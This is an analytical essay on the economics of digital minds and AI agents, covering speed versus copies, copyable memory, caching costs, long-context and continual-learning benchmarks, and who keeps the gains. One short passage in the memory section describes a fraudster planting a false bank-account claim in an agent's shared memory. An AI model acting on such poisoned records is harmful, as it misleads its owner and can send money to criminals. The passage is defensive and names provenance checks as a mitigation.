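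In the planning test, agents had to make objects in the video game Minecraft. A single agent could look up the recipe for a wall, put six blocks of stone on the grid and make the wall in three turns. A centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent had a useful job, because looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The team's messages also used up rounds that the third agent needed. In the finance test, one agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. Kim and colleagues rated the two tests as almost equally complex (0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1), which suggests that the difference came from how well the work could be divided.

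Teams also used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. At those ratios, using ten copies would raise the bill for the 100-hour project from $200 to between $320 and $1,240, compared with $600 for the fast mind. The experiment's teams had no more than four agents, so the cost for ten could be higher.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended not to help once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. Office tasks were a partial exception, with a decentralized team gaining 6% even though single agents already scored 63%. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in July 2026, presents the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a structure, not a universal principle. The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of the cases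 used to check it. Today's models are much stronger than those in the experiment, so the rule would now favour a single agent more often on these tests, though perhaps not on the harder tasks that people give to newer models.

These results do not measure the value of speed directly, because every agent ran at its ordinary rate. The planning result shows that dividing a sequential task can make the work worse without making it faster. Amdahl's law leaves out this drop in quality because it assumes that copies do no harm while they wait.

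Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone, even though software development might seem easier to divide because programmers have always worked in teams. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested a wider range of team sizes in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, whose title refers to a book in which the software engineer Fred Brooks argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. They had between 1 and 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system, and counted the tokens used.

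As teams grew, the number of tokens per agent fell, reached its lowest point at about eight agents for most of the applications, and then rose. Wu and colleagues attribute the rise to coordination. Eight agents can form 28 pairs and 32 agents can form 496, so communication grows quickly when every agent talks to every other. They call eight the most efficient size, but tokens per agent don't measure how soon a team finished or how good its application was. Total tokens rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent always used the fewest.

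A second experiment by Wu and colleagues measured both quality and time. They compared a team of agents, each with a fixed role and organised around a coordinator, with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on five web applications. The team completed 85.7% of the required functions and Claude Code 82.0%, using almost the same number of tokens. The team was slower, averaging 214.5 seconds against 159.7 for Claude Code, but one application accounts for most of that gap, and without it the team was only about 6% slower. These jobs took a few minutes each, and a project of several weeks may contain more work that agents can do in parallel.

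### Hanson's seven reasons

Finishing a project early is only one reason to want a fast mind. Hanson lists seven factors that would determine how fast emulations run, and some favour moderate speeds.

An emulation that controls a machine would need to react about as fast as the machine moves. Human reaction times are a fraction of a second, about as long as an arm or a leg takes to swing. Smaller bodies move more quickly, so an emulation in a small robot would need to run faster. If the robot's limbs swung like pendulums, a body a hundredth as tall as a person's would need a mind about ten times as fast. Beyond that point, extra speed would add cost but do little to improve control.

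Emulations that often talk to each other would also want to run at the same speed, so Hanson expects them to cluster at a few standard speeds, and those that talk mostly to people would stay near human speed. Distance sets a further limit, because a fast mind notices delays that a slow one doesn't. If a delay of a tenth of a subjective second is just noticeable, then at 1,000x the limit is a ten-thousandth of a second, in which light can make a round trip between two places 15 kilometres apart. Two emulations at that speed could chat naturally across a city but not between cities.

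Hanson's fourth factor is the length of a project. If the economy doubles in size every few years, a project that takes several years may be out of date by the time it finishes. Competition is an even stronger reason for speed. The value of an hour in the owner's rule then varies widely, since a single hour may decide who wins the whole prize. But faster thinking shortens only the thinking part of a project. If two rivals must each wait 20 hours for the same laboratory in the 100-hour project, a mind at 50x finishes only 6.4 hours before one at 10x, although it thinks five times as fast.

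The fifth factor is negotiation and argument, where an emulation could gain by thinking further ahead than the other side. Hanson infers that emulations in the higher ranks of an organisation would run faster, because more is at stake in their arguments.

The sixth is coordination, which bears most directly on the choice between speed and copies. When two tasks have to fit together closely, an owner can use two emulations that talk to each other or one faster emulation that does both. The single emulation may be less skilled at one of the tasks and loses time switching between them, but it doesn't have to explain its plans to a colleague. Hanson thinks this would be especially valuable in design and management. He imagines one very fast emulation writing every part of a large software project, or filling the top thousand management jobs in a big organisation. Its subordinates would speed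 up temporarily to meet with it.

Kim and colleagues' experiments with AI systems give this argument some support. In the Minecraft test, a single agent did better than a team because it held the whole plan itself. In the finance test, though, the team did far better than the single agent, even though its members had to exchange messages. Hanson's fast manager would therefore make the most sense where decisions depend closely on each other, and less where the main problem is the amount of material to read.

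The seventh factor is rest. If emulations need sleep and leisure as people do, an owner could run those hours very fast so that the worker is hardly ever away. Eight hours of sleep at 1,000x would take about 29 seconds. This advantage has no obvious equivalent for AI systems, which don't sleep.

Hanson doesn't quantify these factors, so we can't tell from them which speeds would be most common, but they suggest that a single best speed is unlikely. The same owner might want a thousand emulations at human speed to serve customers, a few at ten times that speed to run machinery, and one at a much higher speed to design the product.

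### Where speed stops paying

In the 100-hour project, a mind running at 50x speed finishes in 21.6 hours and spends 20 of them waiting. Making it infinitely fast would save another 1.6 hours, less than getting a delivery two hours earlier would. Once thinking is fast, the owner gets more from spending money on the outside world, for example on a second laboratory or a supplier with stock nearby, than on more speed.

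Even ordinary AI systems can spend a large share of their time waiting. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* cites a study by Anthropic of its own staff, which found that AI agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If each session had to finish before the employee could do anything else, a model 2.5 times as fast would shorten it by only 12%, and an infinitely fast one by 20%. But the study also found that agents working with employees put in six times as many hours as the employees did, so each person was probably running several at once, and much of the waiting may have delayed nothing important. Even so, a faster model would often reach the next pause sooner and wait longer for a person to review its work.

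AI agents are starting to propose hypotheses and design experiments, so scientists may soon have far more ideas than they can test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, identifies how to validate these ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

A long backlog of untested ideas can help a laboratory that can tell which ones are best. If it can run ten experiments a year, it may do better by choosing them from a thousand ideas than from twenty. But if the ten it chooses are no better than those it would have chosen from twenty, the other 990 ideas add nothing to its results.

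Waiting for results holds a faster mind back much less in fields where software can check the work. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that mathematics and other formal fields will speed up first. A program such as Lean can verify a proof without waiting for a person or a laboratory, so a faster mind can try an idea, learn that it fails and try another within minutes, whereas a biology experiment on cell growth still takes as long as the cells need to grow.

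Some delays involve thinking that a digital mind could take over. Finding enough patients for a clinical trial often takes a long time, partly because staff have to read medical records to see who qualifies. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests that AI systems could do much of that reading. The trial would start earlier, though patients would take just as long to respond to the drug. A fast mind might also prepare an application for approval so carefully that the regulator asks no further questions, but it can't shorten a fixed period for public comment.

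Extra thinking can also reduce the number of times a project has to wait. Suppose the 20 hours in the example are four experiments of 5 hours each. A mind at 50x could spend another 80 subjective hours deciding which experiments are worth running, which would take 1.6 hours of clock time. If it found one of them unnecessary, the project would finish in 18.2 hours, below the supposed minimum of 20. Amdahl's law gives a fixed minimum only if the list of tasks is fixed. The chance to skip experiments is probably the best argument for very high speeds in experimental work, but it depends on how well a mind can predict experimental results by thinking, which speed alone doesn't improve.

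### Weak links in the whole economy

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies in weak-link models, where output requires many different tasks and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) use such a model to argue that essential tasks that are hard to improve may limit growth, even when machines become extremely good at everything else. They point to farming and manufacturing, which machines made far more productive. As a result, both now make up a smaller share of the economy, while spending has moved to services that were harder to automate.

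How much the weak links limit total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily an economy can replace one task with more of another. An elasticity of zero means it can't. Suppose digital minds make a share s of all tasks, measured by cost, k times as productive, while the people and equipment in other tasks stay where they are. If the elasticity is one half, total output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k), the same formula as Amdahl's law.

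Other elasticities give very different results. If digital minds became infinitely productive at tasks that make up half of all costs, output would rise by 26% with an elasticity of one quarter, double with an elasticity of one half, and reach 16 times its original level with an elasticity of 0.8. At an elasticity of one or more, the remaining tasks would not limit output. Economists who agree on how fast digital minds will be and which tasks they can do could therefore still disagree widely about how much richer these minds will make the world.

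The elasticity is also likely to be higher over long periods, because people redesign their work to avoid whatever is slow. A drug company can't do without animal tests this year, but it might eventually replace some of them with simulations if regulators come to trust the results. In the 100-hour project, a change like that would replace some of the 20 hours of waiting with thinking, which a faster mind could do more quickly.

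## What is a lasting, copyable memory worth to an owner?

While speed lets a mind finish its work sooner, memory can remove part of the work, because a mind that remembers the last job doesn't have to relearn the same things for the next one. A mechanic may need months to learn the quirks of one factory's machines, and the factory bears that cost again each time it hires a new one. If the mechanic were a digital mind that forgot nothing, the factory could pay for the learning once and then copy the trained mind.

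### Training paid for once

If teaching a skill costs F and running each copy costs c, then each of n copies costs F ÷ n + c. With people, the employer pays F for every worker. Suppose a course in an obscure branch of tax law costs $1 million and makes each copy's work worth $500 more a year. An owner with 100 copies would gain only $50,000 a year, but an owner with 100,000 copies would gain $50 million. Large owners could therefore afford much deeper training than any employer gives a person. AI companies already train a model once and serve every customer from the same weights.

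However, the owner needs enough tax work for all those copies and has to recover the cost of the training before it goes out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), the new model scored 6.2 points higher on OpenAI's own test of professional work and wrote 22% fewer tokens. If an owner of 10,000 copies had bought the tax course for the September model, two months of use would have brought in about $830,000, less than the course cost. Unless the training could move to the new model, the owner would have to choose between the older model with tax training and a better general model without it. An emulation's training would presumably last longer, because it would go out of date only as fast as tax law changes.

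### A firm staffed by copies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel extends these savings to a whole company in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The essay makes the strongest case for the value of copyable memory. It concerns future AI systems that can do almost anything a person can, and explicitly excludes emulations.

Patel first argues that a company could run a million copies of its best engineer, with the engineer's judgment and unwritten know-how intact, or copy a whole team whose members work well together. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI version of him could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and handle every negotiation.

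Patel imagines a central "mega-Sundar" that sends out specialised copies and absorbs what they learn through written summaries, direct exchange of internal representations, or edits to its own weights. People take years to pass on what they know, but these copies would do it almost at once. A company made of software could even reproduce itself. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that successful companies fail to clone themselves because they consist of people, who can't be copied.

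Patel expects such firms to grow very large. The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because dealing with employees is often cheaper than negotiating a new contract for every task. Dealing with copies would be cheaper still. But Patel thinks these firms would still need profits and losses to correct them, because a firm that plans everything internally can lose touch with what customers want. He also expects a firm's advantage to shift from its staff to its data. For example, hiring Tesla's engineers would not give General Motors the millions of hours of driving data that trained Tesla's self-driving model.

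Patel gives only a 25% probability that such firms would work roughly this way. The claim about copying is better supported, since anyone with the weights and the hardware can already run a thousand identical copies of an AI model. The claim about merging assumes that the firm perfectly preserves the know-how of millions of copies, which no system comes close to doing.

Even perfect merging would have diminishing returns, because copies that do the same job often learn the same things. Suppose a job holds 1,000 useful lessons and each worker comes across one of them at random each day. A lone worker would need about 20 years to find them all. A thousand copies that pooled their findings would have about 630 after one day. Ten thousand copies would have nearly all of them, which is only 1.6 times as many lessons for ten times the hardware. Copying one manager 30,000 times would also copy that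 manager's blind spots, and no colleague would be different enough to notice them. Patel himself expects a worse conflict of interest at the top, between AI managers who know everything about the firm and shareholders who know roughly nothing.

Copying an emulation would also copy its skill, but early emulations could not merge what they learned after being copied. An owner could pick the copy that had learned most in a month and replace the others with duplicates of it, but would lose whatever the others had learned. AI systems, by contrast, can exchange notes very easily, but reading a colleague's notes may not give them the colleague's skill.

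### Knowledge that leaves with the worker

In the 1960s the economist Gary Becker distinguished general training, which is useful to any employer, from specific training, which is useful to only one. The mechanic's knowledge of one factory is specific. No other employer would pay her for it, and the factory can't hire anyone else who already has it, so both lose if she leaves. They can therefore bargain over who keeps the value of her staying.

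Suppose a factory worker who knows the machines could earn $60,000 a year elsewhere. A replacement would ask for the same wage and cost the factory $40,000 in lost output while learning the machines. The factory would therefore pay her up to $40,000 extra to keep her. If they split that amount evenly, she gets $20,000 on top of the $60,000.

Suppose the factory records how she diagnoses and repairs each fault, and the records cut the cost of training a replacement to $10,000. Her extra pay, which is half that cost, falls by $15,000 to $5,000. If she stays, the records transfer $15,000 from her to the factory. If she leaves, they save $30,000 of output that would otherwise be lost. An owner would count both amounts as the value of memory, but only the $30,000 is a gain to the economy as a whole.

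The mechanic can anticipate this. She might demand payment for writing the records, leave out the most useful parts, or learn less about machines that only one employer owns. The even split is also an assumption, and a mechanic who badly needs the job would get less. A system that watches her work could capture some of what she won't write down and some of what she can't put into words.

The owner of a digital mind normally controls the copy that holds the knowledge, so the mind can't threaten to take that knowledge away. An emulation with a legal right to quit could make the threat, but it would have little effect if the owner had other copies that knew the same things and were willing to stay. Records of past negotiations might also help an owner in the next one.

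### Spreading the methods of the best workers

The best-known evidence on capturing workers' know-how comes from *Generative AI at Work*, in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied an AI assistant that suggested replies to support agents during customer chats. The assistant was trained on the company's past conversations, including data on which ones its best agents had handled. The study covered 5,179 agents, according to the research review in *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting.

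In the 2023 version of the study, the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14% on average. New and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced hardly improved. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds that turnover fell among agents who had the tool, which would also save the employer some training.

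This pattern is consistent with the assistant passing on the best agents' methods, but any competent assistant might help beginners most, because they have the most to learn. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond also found that the less skilled agents began to write more like the skilled ones, which makes the first explanation more likely. If it is right, the best agents supplied much of the valuable material and gained the least from it. Productivity figures don't measure whether they also lost bargaining power, but a company that can bring a beginner up to standard in two months has less reason to pay extra to keep a veteran.

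Workers at other companies also find such tools useful. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports on a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, where 77% of the agents surveyed agreed that AI suggestions made them faster and 64% agreed that the suggestions were of good quality.

### What remembering costs

A language model's weights don't store a customer's earlier requests, so the model has to reread that history each time it uses it. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, so a history of 250,000 tokens, about as long as two novels, costs $2 to read. An agent that rereads the history at each step of a 100-step task would cost $200, not counting the text it writes.

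Caching makes this much cheaper. The provider saves the model's notes from its first reading and reuses them if a new request begins with exactly the same text. Reading a million tokens from the cache costs $0.40, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as a 60% cut from the previous model's price. The first reading costs more than usual because the customer pays to store the notes for a minimum of either 30 minutes or 12 hours. OpenAI states that these storage rates replace the ordinary input charge.

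| Times the model reads a 250,000-token history | No cache | Cached for 30 minutes | Cached for 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| 2 | $4.00 | $2.60 | $5.10 |
| 3 | $6.00 | $2.70 | $5.20 |
| 100 | $200.00 | $12.40 | $14.90 |

The short cache pays for itself on the second reading and the long one on the third, if those readings happen before the cache expires. These prices apply only below 272,000 tokens, according to Mynavi News. For the older model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists doubled input and cache rates for the whole of any longer request, so reading a 500,000-token history costs $10 without the cache and $1 with it.

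Storing the text costs almost nothing. A 250,000-token history takes up about a megabyte, and OpenAI charges ten cents a day per gigabyte for searchable files, with the first gigabyte free. The model's cache of its calculations on that text is far larger, about 90 gigabytes for Mistral Large 2 on Erdil's figures. Newer models may need less, but the cache still occupies hardware that the provider could use for other customers. Keeping one history ready all year by paying for a new 12-hour cache twice a day would cost an owner $3,650.

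A cheaper method is to search the file and read only the relevant passages. One search costs a quarter of a cent and reading 5,000 tokens of results costs four cents, while reading the whole history from the cache costs ten cents. But the search may miss something important, and the model can't search for forgotten information if nothing in its current context indicates that the information exists.

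Giving a model room for more text can also make it worse at other things. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compared long-text and short-text versions of small open models, and the long-text versions did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons. Larger models may not decline as much.

### Finding a fact and following a story

GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on finding planted items in very long texts, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. On texts half as long, the models scored 100% and 91.5%, respectively.

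An owner usually wants memory to do more than retrieve facts. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested two harder abilities. State tracking is working out how things stand after a long series of changes, such as which orders remain open in a market after thousands of purchases, sales and cancellations. Pattern learning is inferring a habit from many examples, such as predicting a chess player's next move from a long record of their games. An assistant would need both abilities to manage a client's affairs and learn the client's tastes from years of correspondence.

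The strongest models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, had almost perfect scores on finding facts. But with about half a million tokens of text, they often did no better than crude guessing rules on three of the state-tracking tasks. Scores for pattern learning also fell on long texts, although more examples should have made the patterns easier to learn. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code on the tracking tasks. An agent that could write a short program could easily follow cups as someone swaps them, so the test probably understates what agents can do with well-organised data. It is more informative about untidy material such as a long email thread.

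Two other tests found that high scores can hide weaknesses. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), leading models did well on long texts, but their scores dropped sharply when the questions became harder. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on texts of up to a million tokens and found that most models' scores declined gradually up to 128,000 tokens. Beyond that length, some fell much more sharply than others.

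### Learning from experience

To find out what memory adds, researchers can run the same system twice, once with its earlier experience and once without. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, did this in six fields, including software, sales forecasting and poker. In one task, a system had to answer 40 questions about a database with obscure table names. A system that remembered what the names meant could answer the later questions with fewer searches. Their measure of learning was:

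gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (highest possible score − score without)

A gain of 100% would mean the system had used experience to learn everything it lacked. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in view. More elaborate memory systems did worse. With GPT-5.4, keeping the full history produced a 20.1% gain and cost $18.40 per run, while a system that condensed its experience into a playbook produced an 8.6% gain and cost $62.80.

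In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents a series of related machine-learning problems, with half an hour for each. After a quarter of the time, agents that kept their earlier work led those that started afresh by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline the lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still scored higher with their earlier work. Memory worked much like extra speed here, bringing good answers sooner but hardly improving the final ones, so its value would depend on how much the owner gained from finishing early. Most of the comparisons rest on a single pair of runs each, so the result for any one agent is less certain than the average.

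Newer models learn well in short games. For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) invented 20 text games with odd hidden rules that players had to learn by trial and error. In one, players earn promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch rather than by working hard. Claude Opus 5.5 reached an average peak score of 80.1 over five or ten rounds, compared with 84.3 for the best human player. Claude averaged 61.0 across all rounds to that player's 53.5, but the human improved faster from round to round.

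Li and colleagues also found that complete records could be more useful than summaries. After failing to make a gem from one combination of ingredients, an agent running Claude Opus 5 wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. An agent with the full record could have corrected the mistake. Complete records gave the best scores with the model Kimi K3 but not with Opus 5. Where they do help, an owner has to weigh the benefit against the expense, because complete records cost the most to reread.

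OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem in its coding agent, Codex. When the context window filled up, earlier versions summarised the work so far and could lose why a repair had failed. With GPT-6 Astra, Codex can keep notes as it works and search the earlier text.

Office work has proved harder than games. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) consists of 120 series of five assignments, written by professionals, in which later assignments build on earlier ones. In one series, an agent lists the bug fixes that affect a company's chip, uses the list to diagnose a fault, adapts the fixes, checks the chip's security and drafts a notice for customers. Even with feedback and a second attempt, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the series. These figures don't measure memory alone, because the later assignments have longer checklists and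 a failure ends the series.

Having the right information is often not enough to do a job well. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents handle requests from bank customers without being given the bank's policies. The best published success rate was around 25%. When the testers gave the models the necessary documents directly, the best model succeeded only about 40% of the time. A new employee with a complete manual can have the same trouble, but usually overcomes it with practice.

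The models in these tests could not change their weights, so whatever the agents learned was in their notes, files and context. Some customers have been able to adjust the weights through fine-tuning, which means training a model further on their own examples. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, and existing users' fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires the base models. Current AI systems can keep records indefinitely, but they are still far from turning a year in a job into the lasting skill a good employee would gain. Their skill improves mainly when the developer trains a new model, which the owner's competitors can usually buy too.

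### When memory becomes a liability

Records go out of date, and a system that relies on them may do worse than one with no memory. Halfway through Asawa and colleagues' database task, the tables get new names and formats. Systems often kept using early mistaken conclusions even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

Records can also be false because someone planted them. A fraudster might claim by email that a supplier has a new bank account, and an agent might save the claim as a fact. If a thousand copies share one memory, the fraudster needs to fool only one of them. The owner can limit the damage by recording where each entry came from and requiring approval for important ones, but each check slows sharing.

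The law sometimes requires an owner to erase information. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data. Deleting a customer's file is easy, but the company may also have to find the summaries, backups and copies that drew on it. If the information has shaped a model's weights, there is no separate entry to delete, and the surest remedy is to retrain the model without it. An emulation that had met the customer would be as hard to make forget as a human employee, and the company would have the same problem with every copy.

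Being copyable makes a digital mind's memory more valuable to its owner, but it also makes leaks more serious. A competitor who hires away an employee gets one person's recollections and has to keep paying that person. A thief who copies a digital mind's memory could get everything the mind has learned about every client, and the owner might not notice. Some business customers can arrange for OpenAI to retain none of their data. This reduces what a thief could take from OpenAI, but the customers then have to store and protect the history themselves.

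A company may also find it hard to leave an outside provider that holds the only record of how its business works. If teaching a rival service the same things would cost $40,000 in staff time, the provider could charge up to $40,000 more than the rival before switching became worthwhile. A customer that keeps its own plain-text copy is in a much stronger bargaining position, since GPT-6.2 Astra could read 250,000 tokens of it for $2. Cached notes and fine-tuned weights don't make switching easier, because they work only with the model that produced them.

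## Who keeps the gain?

A digital mind's usefulness limits what a customer would pay for its work, but the price also depends on how little competing sellers would accept. Suppose a digital tax adviser does work worth $100,000 a year to a client and costs $10,000 a year to run. A company that had the only such adviser could charge nearly $100,000. If twenty companies had equally good ones, each could win clients by undercutting the others, so the price would fall towards $10,000 and clients would keep almost all of the gain.

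### Hanson's pricing formula

In an interview for Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson described where wages would settle if companies could quickly make as many brain emulations as they wanted. As a formula:

yearly wage = c + F ÷ n + e

As before, c is the cost of running one copy, F is the training cost and n is the number of copies. The new term, e, is the extra payoff needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the same type of job.

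An owner who trains a digital mind can't recover the training money by leaving the market. If two owners had each trained a tax adviser, they could undercut each other until the wage covered only the hardware. An owner who foresees this won't train a second adviser unless they expect the work to pay more than that. Without a second adviser, the first owner can charge as much as clients are willing to pay.

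Suppose the hardware costs $10,000 a year, the training costs $1 million and goes out of date after a year, and the extra payoff is $1,000 per copy.

| Trained copies | Hardware | Training per copy | Extra payoff | Yearly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,011,000 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $12,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $1 | $1,000 | $11,001 |

A single copy would cost ten times what its work is worth, and the owner would need at least 12 copies to bring the wage below $100,000. With a million copies, the wage would be $11,001, so a client with $100,000 worth of work would keep about $89,000 of it. Other clients would gain less, since people would also hire advisers for jobs worth barely more than the wage.

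The extra payoff of $1,000 a year per copy comes to $1 billion a year across a million copies, on training that cost $1 million. That return would attract a third and a fourth competitor, so the extra payoff would probably shrink as the market grew, unless something besides the cost of training kept competitors out.

Hanson's own estimate allows wages to stay further above the cost of hardware. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he expects almost all wages to fall to no more than about four times that cost by the time developers have scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. If hardware cost $10,000, wages could be up to about $40,000. He assumes competitive markets with little regulation, partly because they are easier to analyse.

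### Four ways to divide the gain

The gain from the same adviser can go to very different people. Under open competition, it goes to customers, as in the example with a million copies. For an AI system, the price per token is the equivalent of a wage.

If chips or electricity are scarce, their suppliers can keep the gain. Suppose there are only enough chips to run 1,000 advisers, but 5,000 clients each have work worth $100,000 a year. Companies with equally good advisers would bid against each other for the chips until the hardware cost nearly $100,000 a year per adviser. The chips' owners would then earn almost $90,000 more per adviser than they need to keep the chips in use, a surplus economists call rent. The companies that trained the advisers would earn hardly anything extra.

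A company with a secret or legally protected model can charge for whatever its model does better than the next best one. Suppose a client has work worth $100,000, and a freely available adviser can do $70,000 worth of it for $11,000. The client gains $59,000 by using that adviser, so they would pay at most $41,000 for a protected adviser that does all the work. If the protected adviser also costs $11,000 to provide, its owner keeps up to $30,000, which is the difference in value between the two advisers' work. The owner's share shrinks as the freely available adviser improves, even if the protected one remains just as useful.

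Digital minds that own themselves would collect their own wages. Faster ones would tend to be richer, but free copying could leave most of them with little to spend after paying for hardware.

### Prices in 2026

The market for cheaper AI models now looks a lot like open competition. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, at $6 per million output tokens and cut the price to $1.20 on July 30, according to Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026). Without the cut, Luna would have lost to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* reports pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. By November, GPT-6 Luna cost 50 cents, according to Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026).

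Lower costs explain only part of the fall in Luna's price, since OpenAI's serving costs had dropped much less. Competitors have kept cutting their prices too. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports new price cuts by the Chinese companies DeepSeek and MiniMax in the same week that two American companies released open models for businesses.

Over a longer period, customers have gained far more. Libnanews cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of a model that scored 64.8% on a broad test of knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024. Customers who needed only that level of ability could then buy it for less than 1/280 of the original price.

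The best models still sell at a premium. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists both Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at $40 per million output tokens, nearly nine times the $4.50 that Alibaba charges for Qwen4-Max. This premium fits the protected-model case, but recent price cuts could shrink it. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less than its predecessor, and the surcharge for fast service has also fallen. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $10, a third of what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

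### Who made money

A company's accounts show how much of its customers' money it kept, though not how much those customers gained. NVIDIA, which designs most of the leading AI chips, reported an operating profit of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25. SK hynix, a South Korean maker of the memory that such chips need, kept 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit (SK hynix, 2026). That is about $62 billion at the exchange rate in Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026).

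The two best-known developers of AI models lost money in the third quarter. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Jin, *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*).

| Company | Revenue in the quarter | Operating result | Result as a share of revenue |
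|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion profit | 67% |
| SK hynix | about $78 billion | about $62 billion profit | 80% |
| Anthropic | $17 billion | $0.6 billion loss | −3% |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | $10.9 billion loss (adjusted) | −109% |

So far, suppliers of scarce hardware have kept much more of the gain than the developers who rent or buy it. SK hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030, and has in effect sold all its main types of memory through 2029. Nvidia has to pay for that scarcity too. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of long-term memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). But some of Nvidia's own profit comes from chip designs that competitors can't legally copy, and that part belongs to the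 protected case.

Anthropic's accounts show how scarce hardware can absorb a developer's gain. The company spent $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic secured $5 billion of compute through short-term commitments, which the company says cost significantly more than its long-term contracts and were the main cause of its $567 million operating loss. Customers gained less, from price cuts and discounts that reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

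The loss makes Anthropic's business look weaker than it is, because it includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, the company would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. OpenAI also has to spend money on its next model, so its much larger loss doesn't prove that its models cost more to run than customers pay. Leading developers have to train again within months, so they keep paying the training cost in Hanson's formula.

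By November, Anthropic had committed to spend $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on computing capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). These contracts will protect the company from rising rents if chips stay scarce. But if chips become plentiful, competitors could rent them for less and undercut Anthropic, which would still have to pay the agreed price.

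Truthdig's *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can never earn the trillions they need, because cheap open-weight models can do most of what people want. At the prices it quotes, writing 75 twenty-page papers would cost 47 cents with a small Alibaba model and about $40 with a leading American one. The essay concludes that almost nobody has a use for the expensive models.

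Sales so far suggest otherwise. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. At $40 for 75 papers, each paper costs about 53 cents, so a customer who needs a good one may not care that one from another model would cost less than a cent. The price difference matters more when agents use billions of tokens. The essay is more convincing in arguing that a developer can't charge much for work that a cheap model does equally well.

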